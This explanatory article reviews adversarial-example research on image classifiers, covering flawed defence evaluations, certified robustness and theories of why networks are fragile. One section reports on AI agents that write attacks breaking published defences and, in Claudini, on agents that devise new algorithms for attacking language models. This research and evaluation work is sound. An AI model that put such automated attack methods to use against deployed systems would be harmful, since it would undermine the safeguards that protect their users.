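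Testing a defence by purifying each picture only once can miss most of the danger. If an altered picture fools the system on 20% of random draws, a single trial will usually count it as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of success. Kassis and colleagues also broke a version that takes a majority vote over many purified copies, which should reduce the role of chance in the result for each picture.

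Talluri recommends at least 50 draws in such tests. The randomised defence from 2026 scored 76.63% against an attack that averaged over only 20 draws, which is one reason to treat that score as provisional. Talluri also cites a 2025 study in which TRADES, a form of adversarial training, masked gradients under some training settings, so a defence that uses adversarial training can still get an unreliable score.

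### Two disputes from 2024

Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs pictures before classification, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. Security specialists had peer-reviewed it, and the guidelines had been out for five years. Carlini re-tested it the same year and published the result as *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses: Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre*.

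The results were less one-sided for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in August 2024. It shows a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. It appeared to rival the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked to people like the target category, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

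The re-test published that November, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, traced much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking and reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. Fort replied in January 2025 that the attack code had a bug that let some changes grow to as much as 20 times the permitted limit. Within that limit, Fort wrote, the defence kept some robustness, and successful attacks often also changed what people saw in the picture.

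The original claim did not hold even after the correction. With the limit enforced, the re-test still cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A network trained with PGD in 2017 does four times as well on CIFAR-10. The episode also shows that coding errors in an attack can make a defence look worse than it is. Fort could find this error because the attack code was public.

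### Re-tests by AI agents

Re-testing a defence takes an expert days or weeks, so researchers have begun to ask whether AI could do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of a defence and asked them to write a program that broke it. The models could run code, read the results and try again. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

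The benchmark has 51 defences taken from real research code and 24 that two researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. The best model on the real code, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six of the 51, but 18 of the 24 exercises.

The team split the job into four stages to see where the models got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of them, and a many-step attack on 11. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never worked out how to get round this, although methods had been public since 2018. Giving it a paper that described a successful attack on the same defence didn't help much.

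Scores rose within months. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at ICML in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and all the agents together broke 37%. Those models are well over a year old, so agents in late 2026 can do at least this well. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the first round of tests cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new algorithms for attacking language models, and ended up with ones that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without access to the earlier methods, so they were mainly improving on human ideas. *Claudini* argues that such automated search should become the minimum test for any defence. Tramèr and colleagues' argument against automation applies most clearly to a fixed set of attacks, whereas an agent can read a new defence and write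 an attack to suit it.

### Why the errors kept coming back

Most of the thirteen teams whose defences failed in 2020 had tried to build an adaptive attack, so ignorance of the guidelines explains only some of the failures. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how their own defence differed. They suspected that reports of earlier re-tests had contributed to this by giving only the final attack, without the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it. Their own paper therefore records each wrong guess.

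Complicated defences were harder to test. The designers of one detector attacked it using a single loss that combined four goals. There was almost no way to balance the goals, and the attack mostly failed. Tramèr and colleagues beat the same detector by making a confidently misclassified image and gradually moving it towards the original until the detector accepted it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried.

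Publication also favours mistakes that inflate scores. If a hundred teams test new ideas and a few make such a mistake, those few will tend to have the most impressive results and the best chance of acceptance. Reviewers who read only the paper can spot an impossible number, such as 40% accuracy on grey squares, but they can't see errors in the code.

Few people re-test a defence after it is published. Researchers have shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences don't work, but Carlini and colleagues note that the field doesn't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so re-tests tend to cover eight or more at once. Many defences are also hard to test. For their benchmark, the team selected 211 varied papers with public code, and after a few hours' work on each could get the code running for only 46.

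Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that poor testing has slowed progress, even on "toy" problems such as small changes to pictures. When a defence is wrongly reported as successful, other researchers spend time building on it and then more time showing that it fails. This probably wasted less time after 2020 in work on adversarial training, where AutoAttack usually gives a score close to the lowest anyone has found. It wasted more in work on detectors, purifiers and randomised defences, which still have no standard test.

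## 2017 to 2026: robustness that can be proved

A robustness score measured with attacks can fall as soon as someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a mathematical proof of robustness, so a new attack can't overturn it. Researchers produce certificates by bounding what each layer of a network can output, by taking a vote over noisy copies of the picture, or by building networks whose scores can only change slowly as the picture changes. All of these methods reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy is 41.78%, while the top model on RobustBench has 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attacks.

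### Checking every permitted change

Suppose a network labels a picture correctly. Its lead is the correct category's logit minus the largest of the others. A verifier looks for the smallest lead that any permitted change can produce:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ correct logit − largest other logit ].

If this minimum is above zero, the picture has no adversarial example within the budget.

The minimum is hard to find exactly. Most networks consist of units called ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If each unit were fixed as on or off, the problem would be linear and easy to solve. But a change to the picture can switch units on or off, and 100 units that could each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations.

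According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete by linking it to satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. ReLUs can imitate logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes a + b − 1 outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an "and". One can therefore turn any formula into a network that has an adversarial example only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A fast verifier for all networks would also solve satisfiability quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

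A proof of robustness covers the worst case, and exact verifiers can provide one for some networks. But in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted that no exact verifier had handled a network with more than about 100,000 units, and that even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn.

A faster verifier computes only a pessimistic estimate of the smallest lead. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It starts with the range of each pixel value, such as 92 to 108, and works out the range of every unit in the first layer. It then uses those ranges to work out the ranges in the second layer, and so on. Finally, it compares the lowest possible logit for the correct category with the highest possible logit for each of the others.

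In a small example of how this can fail, a pixel may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 on the 0–1 scale. One unit doubles it, giving 0.8 to 1.2, and another passes it on unchanged. If the lead is the first unit minus 1.5 times the second, it always equals half the pixel value, so it never drops below 0.2. IBP ignores that both units depend on the same pixel. It combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second and gets 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so it can't certify the picture even though it is safe. The errors in these bounds grow from layer to layer.

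Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that the best current verifiers combine quick bounds with exact search. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for example one with an undecided unit on and one with it off, and computes tighter bounds for each.

### Training on the bounds

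Verifiers often fail on networks that were not trained for verification. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified defences, includes a CIFAR-10 network that kept 41% accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255. Three different verifiers, each given a minute per picture, certified none of its answers. Another network kept 40% accuracy under PGD, and one of the same verifiers certified 32%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard, chose to rank networks by their accuracy under attack partly because certificates can badly underestimate robustness.

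The remedy is to compute the training loss from the worst logits that the intervals allow, so that the network learns to keep its intervals narrow. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reported 32.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, but only 49.49% accuracy on clean images.

Tighter bounds ought to help, but Melis and colleagues report that networks trained on them consistently do worse than networks trained on crude intervals. One explanation is that tighter bounds jump about more as the weights change, which makes training harder. Recent methods instead mix the interval loss with adversarial training:

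loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the attacked picture) + α · (loss from the interval bounds).

The true worst-case loss lies between the two, and α sets how much weight each gets. In their own version, Melis and colleagues train the network on the outputs of an adversarially trained teacher network instead of the labels. The best bound-based score in their June 2026 comparison is 35.84%, less than four points above the 2018 result at the same budget.

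Better verifiers would hardly raise these scores. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists an IBP network with 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could add at most about 0.1 percentage points. The network's clean accuracy is only 48.9%, apparently because keeping the intervals narrow limits how well it can learn the task.

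### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Lécuyer and colleagues used it to build the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness, and Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact guarantee in 2019.

The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the picture, runs the network on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. The noise has a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. If the winning category has probability pA and the runner-up has pB, no change with an ℓ2 length below

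R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the winner. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because an attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues found the network whose vote would change fastest. It separates the two categories with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the winner's share falls to

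Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to 75% at worst, and a change of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, a tie. Since a network like this could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

A change of length 0.64 is very small for a photograph. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, and an attacker who spread the change evenly could move each by only 0.42 of a brightness step. The attacker could instead move about 18% of the values by one step each, or a single value by 163 steps.

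The program cannot compute the exact probabilities, so it estimates them from a sample, often 10,000 noisy copies per photograph, and uses a cautious lower limit for pA. The chance of issuing a false certificate is usually set at 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for pA is 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Much larger radii require more noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

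### Removing the noise first

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, recovered much of the lost accuracy by putting a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The guarantee still applies because the theorem holds for any network, and the denoiser and classifier together form a single network. The system certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0. Diffusion purification uses the same components without a proof, and attackers broke it.

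The denoiser sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and produces a picture unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that causes especially bad errors and trained the classifier on the results. In a test on only 100 photographs, they reported certified accuracies of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. The 2022 method with a fine-tuned classifier scored 59% at 1.0 in the same test, a difference of five photographs. These may not be the highest scores, because the ImageNet comparison left out DensePure, another 2022 system, which repeats the denoising and takes a majority vote.

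Even with a denoiser, noise lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2022 method on 250 ImageNet photographs, using a classifier that normally gets 88.6% right. Clean accuracy was 69.6% at σ = 1 and 46.8% at σ = 2. The method also needs a lot of computation, because each certificate takes thousands of runs. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion systems but certifies fewer ImageNet photographs.

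### Why smoothing struggles with the ℓ∞ norm

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, so to cover the box allowed by an ℓ∞ budget, the ball has to reach the box's corners, which are ε√d from the center for a picture with d values. At ε = 8/255, that distance is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 photograph. Even if 99.9% of the votes agreed, certifying a radius of 12.2 would require σ to be about 3.9, almost four times the full range from black to white.

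For small images, the ℓ2 ball certified by smoothing can be barely large enough to contain the ℓ∞ box of allowed changes. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with 24.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 33.38% for the better of two versions of CROWN-IBP, a bound-based method from 2020.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. If a picture has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging every block of four halves the noise, so σ can double without hiding the object. In principle, the σ a picture can tolerate therefore grows in proportion to √d, but ImageNet classifiers already lose a lot of accuracy at σ = 1, about a quarter of the noise required.

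Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem either. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites a series of negative results on smoothing. The best known show that if a certificate relies only on the vote shares, the noise on each pixel has to grow roughly in proportion to √d for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, whatever the noise distribution. More information might help, and the method in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) adds votes under a second noise distribution. But Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues still found in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) that smoothing gave no considerable robustness under the ℓ∞ norm.

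### Networks whose scores change slowly

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the picture by a length r never changes its list of scores by more than L·r. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this constant in 2013 by multiplying the constants of the layers. The limit is usually far too high to be useful, since thirty layers that can each double a change give a limit of about a billion.

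When L is known and small, one run of the network is enough for a certificate:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the most efficient attack lowers the highest score and raises the second by equal amounts. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the radius is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35.

A big lead doesn't protect a network whose scores can change quickly. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, but it disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

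Smoothing is a version of the same idea. If a category's score is Φ⁻¹(p), the score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any original network. The gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' formula.

Designers keep the Lipschitz constant L at 1 by making each layer's weights an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. An ordinary training step breaks this property, and restoring it after each step is slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note in *LipNeXt* (2026) that most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million weights.

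In their own network, LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues multiply the matrix by a small rotation at every training step. This keeps it orthogonal apart from slight errors, which the program corrects once per pass through the training pictures. LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution within one channel preserves lengths only if all it does is shift the picture and perhaps flip the sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. These changes reduced the computation enough to train networks with up to 2 billion weights.

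Transformers don't fit this approach, because attention, their main component, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The design with the highest published AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is a transformer, so it can't be used here without major changes.

Certifying robustness under the ℓ∞ norm requires different units. Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014 that a weighted sum adds up tiny changes to thousands of inputs. A unit can avoid this by comparing its inputs with a list of stored values and outputting the largest difference. If no input changes by more than ε, neither does the output, so the certified radius is half the top class's lead over the runner-up. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proved that standard Lipschitz networks face basic limits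 under the ℓ∞ norm, and introduced SortNet, which extends these largest-difference units by sorting values.

Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet on real CIFAR-10 images and 10 million generated ones. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 reached 41.78%, 1.39 points above the previous best. That still appears to be the highest published figure. In February 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* called Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this test.

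### Certified scores compared

| Test | Norm and budget | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Five-layer network on RobustBench, 2020 | 32.24% | 44.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet with generated pictures, 2023 | 41.78% | 54.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt with generated pictures, 2026 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 108/255 | LipNeXt with generated pictures, 2026 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
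| ImageNet | ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2022 (1,000 photographs) | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser, 2025 (100 photographs) | 64% | 79% |

Only rows with the same test, norm and budget are comparable. LipNeXt's 81.7% and SortNet's 41.78% were measured under very different budgets. LipNeXt's ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets the attacker move each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a brightness step if the change is spread evenly. SortNet's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight steps for every value, a change about 12 times as large in ℓ2 norm.

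At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best certified accuracy rose from CROWN-IBP's 33.38% in 2020 to SortNet's 41.78% in 2023, and has apparently not risen since. That is below the 44.04% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method keeps under AutoAttack. The comparison slightly understates SortNet's performance, because its figure is a proven minimum, while a stronger attack could still lower the 2017 method's.

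On ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, smoothing certifies more than twice as many photographs as LipNeXt, and the gap is too large for the small samples to explain. But LipNeXt needs only one run per photograph, and its certificates don't depend on chance. Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept rising slowly as the network grew, from 21.1% at this budget with 1 billion weights to 22.4% with 2 billion.

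### What a certificate leaves out

Certified accuracy leaves out answers that are stable but wrong, which testers can identify because the test pictures have known labels. A system in use can't screen out these errors the same way, because it has no labels to check its answers against. The LipNeXt network for an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 mislabels 59% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its certificates don't show which ones.

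The proof also applies only to the chosen norm and budget. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, has a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack, its accuracy was 68.8% at 2/255 but 21.0% at 8/255, well below the roughly 35% of networks trained with interval bounds for that budget. Rotating a picture or putting a sticker on the object can exceed any of these budgets. Researchers also disagree about whether small budgets are the right target.

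The certifying program may also contain errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct, and found exploitable flaws in an existing one for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than could exist if that score were correct.

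Brau and colleagues describe a more general weakness. Many programs estimate L by a repeated calculation that approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding can also invalidate a bound, which is a concern for LipNeXt because it trains with low-precision arithmetic.

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing's 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes it unsuitable for critical security uses. That seems too strong as a general objection. Reducing the chance to one in a million takes only about two to two and a half times as many noisy copies for a similar radius. The thousands of runs needed even at 0.1% are a bigger obstacle.

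Within these limits, a correct certificate is permanent. AutoAttack lowered many earlier scores, but no attack can lower SortNet's 41.78% if the proof and the program are correct. Better verification can only raise an existing network's certified accuracy, so researchers can build on a certified result without waiting to see whether someone breaks it.

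## Why the fault has been so hard to remove

Neither adversarial training nor certification rests on an agreed explanation of why networks fail on such small changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that researchers still have no consensus. The cause matters because it determines what a fix would take. If the cause is a lack of training pictures, researchers can collect or generate more, but if no classifier can be both accurate and robust, every defence will have to give up some accuracy or some robustness.

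The linear explanation of 2014 can't be the whole answer. On a linear model, one attack step works as well as many, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that many-step attacks work much better than one-step attacks on real networks. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several other explanations, most of them compatible with one another.

### Rare errors in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suggested in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that if inputs have enough dimensions, even a model with very few errors will have one close to almost every input. They tested this on an artificial task, deciding which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres shared a centre in 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that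 could only move a point along its own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point serves as the north pole. Suppose a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, and all its errors form a single cap around the pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from other points. In 500 dimensions the cap extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, so it is still close to most points. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

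Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from randomised smoothing. To double the distance, this model would have to cut its error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Two findings suggest that real pictures don't behave like the spheres, for which the only fix is to make far fewer errors on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found that errors on MNIST could be much farther from the digits without being rarer. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away on average, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of 1.3. Adversarial training also makes networks more robust even though it increases their errors on ordinary pictures, which the sphere theory doesn't predict.

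In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier. They treat a picture with n brightness values as a point in an n-dimensional cube. If a region fills half the cube, the points within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it fill at least 99.97% of the cube. That distance is small compared with the longest diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55. If cat pictures were spread evenly through the cube and the classifier labelled no more than half of it "cat", nearly every cat picture would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a point it labels as something else.

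Real pictures of cats are nothing like evenly spread, because almost every point in the cube looks like noise. The theorem allows for this with a number U, which measures how many times denser the cats are at their densest point than an even spread would be. The share of cats at risk is at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Nobody knows U for real photographs. If it were 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an invented figure, the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 19, far above RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even if the images are spread uniformly.

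Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels doesn't by itself make classifiers easier to fool. If every MNIST pixel becomes a two-by-two block, the picture has four times as many values, but the change needed to defeat every possible classifier stays the same size relative to the picture, because both double in length. These enlarged digits have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, yet CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool. The team attributes the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's pictures. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because every task has some limit on robustness, and what matters is where that limit lies.

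Some theorems set a limit on how robust any classifier can be. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that such a limit also applies to people, who easily recognise many of the pictures that fool networks. The limit therefore can't explain why networks do so much worse than people.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a different geometric explanation, in which natural pictures form a thin sheet in a much larger space. A network can classify the sheet well and still get points just off it wrong, and there are very many directions off the sheet, along which natural pictures never vary. The paper proved that adversarial training is inefficient because it needs a great many training pictures to cover the space around the sheet. But errors off the sheet can't be the whole problem,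 since the attack on the spheres found errors on the spheres themselves.

### Too few training pictures

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the fault is hard to remove because robust classification takes more examples than ordinary classification. They studied two classes, each a cloud of points scattered around its own centre in d dimensions. With suitable settings, a single example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. To withstand changes of up to ε in every coordinate, any learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, and about ε²√d are enough. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.

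In the proof, the attacker sees the same examples as the learner. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of a centre is close to zero in every dimension, so it falls within the limit on the attacker's changes. The attacker subtracts that estimate from every new point, and the learner can no longer tell the two classes apart. With more examples, the estimate grows towards the true centre until it exceeds the limit.

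The team found the same pattern in experiments on real pictures. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of test pictures. On a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did. MNIST is an exception because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to black or white removes most small changes. Adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

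This explanation predicted that more pictures would help, and they did, first real ones and later synthetic ones. The gains from synthetic pictures are slightly puzzling, because the lower bound covers every way of learning from a fixed set of examples, including training an image generator on them first. The bound still applies when the generator has seen only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The large gains from such generators therefore mean that earlier networks had not learned everything they could from those photographs, so a shortage of data was only part of their problem.

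More training data doesn't always help, either. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found settings in which it lowers a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and cited a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. Each input has one strong clue, which is +1 or −1 and points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the right class.

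With 10,000 weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03, a single clue is right 51.2% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on the average. An attacker who can move every clue by 0.06 reverses the lean of the weak ones, which makes their average almost always wrong. The strong clue hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

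No classifier can combine the advantages of both. To reach 99% accuracy, it must follow the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the 5% of cases where the strong clue is wrong, because otherwise its errors there would exceed 1% of all cases. But an attacker can make the other 95% of cases look exactly like these, with the strong clue pointing one way and the weak clues the other. The classifier then usually follows the weak clues, which are now wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 76%.

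Experiments on real pictures showed a similar conflict. Adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered pictures when there were few training pictures, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when there were more. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third of that needed for one with 60%.

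The theorem depends on the strong clue being unreliable. If the features that survive an attack were enough to identify every object, accuracy and robustness would not conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they are enough in standard image collections. Pictures from different categories are rarely within an attacker's reach of each other, and the paper found no such pairs in the test sets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those sets can exist. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

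That argument shows only that such a classifier exists, and finding one is much harder. Results since 2018 partly support the argument. Larger networks and more training pictures have raised clean and robust accuracy together, but robust networks still make many more errors on clean pictures than the best ordinary ones. People seem to escape this conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues offer one reason, which is that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile clues that people ignore.

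### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs really do contain such clues. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker's worst change:

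E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. An attack then only has to reverse the fragile features. Networks trained separately on the same task learn similar fragile features, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

The best-known evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a wrong category, such as "cat".
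2. Alter the picture slightly, so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and labels only.
5. Test it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also help to identify real cats. The network learned useful patterns in both versions of the experiment. In one, the team chose the wrong categories at random, so the visible shapes carried almost no information about the label. In the other, they always replaced a category with the same wrong one, so the shapes were misleading.

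A second experiment removed the fragile features. For each training picture, the team started from an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced the same response as the original in the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on these altered pictures had good accuracy with and without attacks. When the team used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy without attacks but almost none under attack.

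If this explanation is right, ordinary training will keep producing vulnerable networks however good it gets, and robust networks will give up some useful information. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the explanation may not cover every case. They cite adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. Because of them, removing every fragile feature might still leave some errors an attacker could find.

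### Networks that are too small

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggested that networks may simply have too few weights. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n weights. They proved that fitting them smoothly, so that small changes to the input have small effects, takes about n·d, where d is the number of dimensions. If a network has p weights, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about

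√(n·d / p).

The proof starts with a single smooth function. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so its chance of fitting n noisy labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L limits how fast the function can change. A network with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

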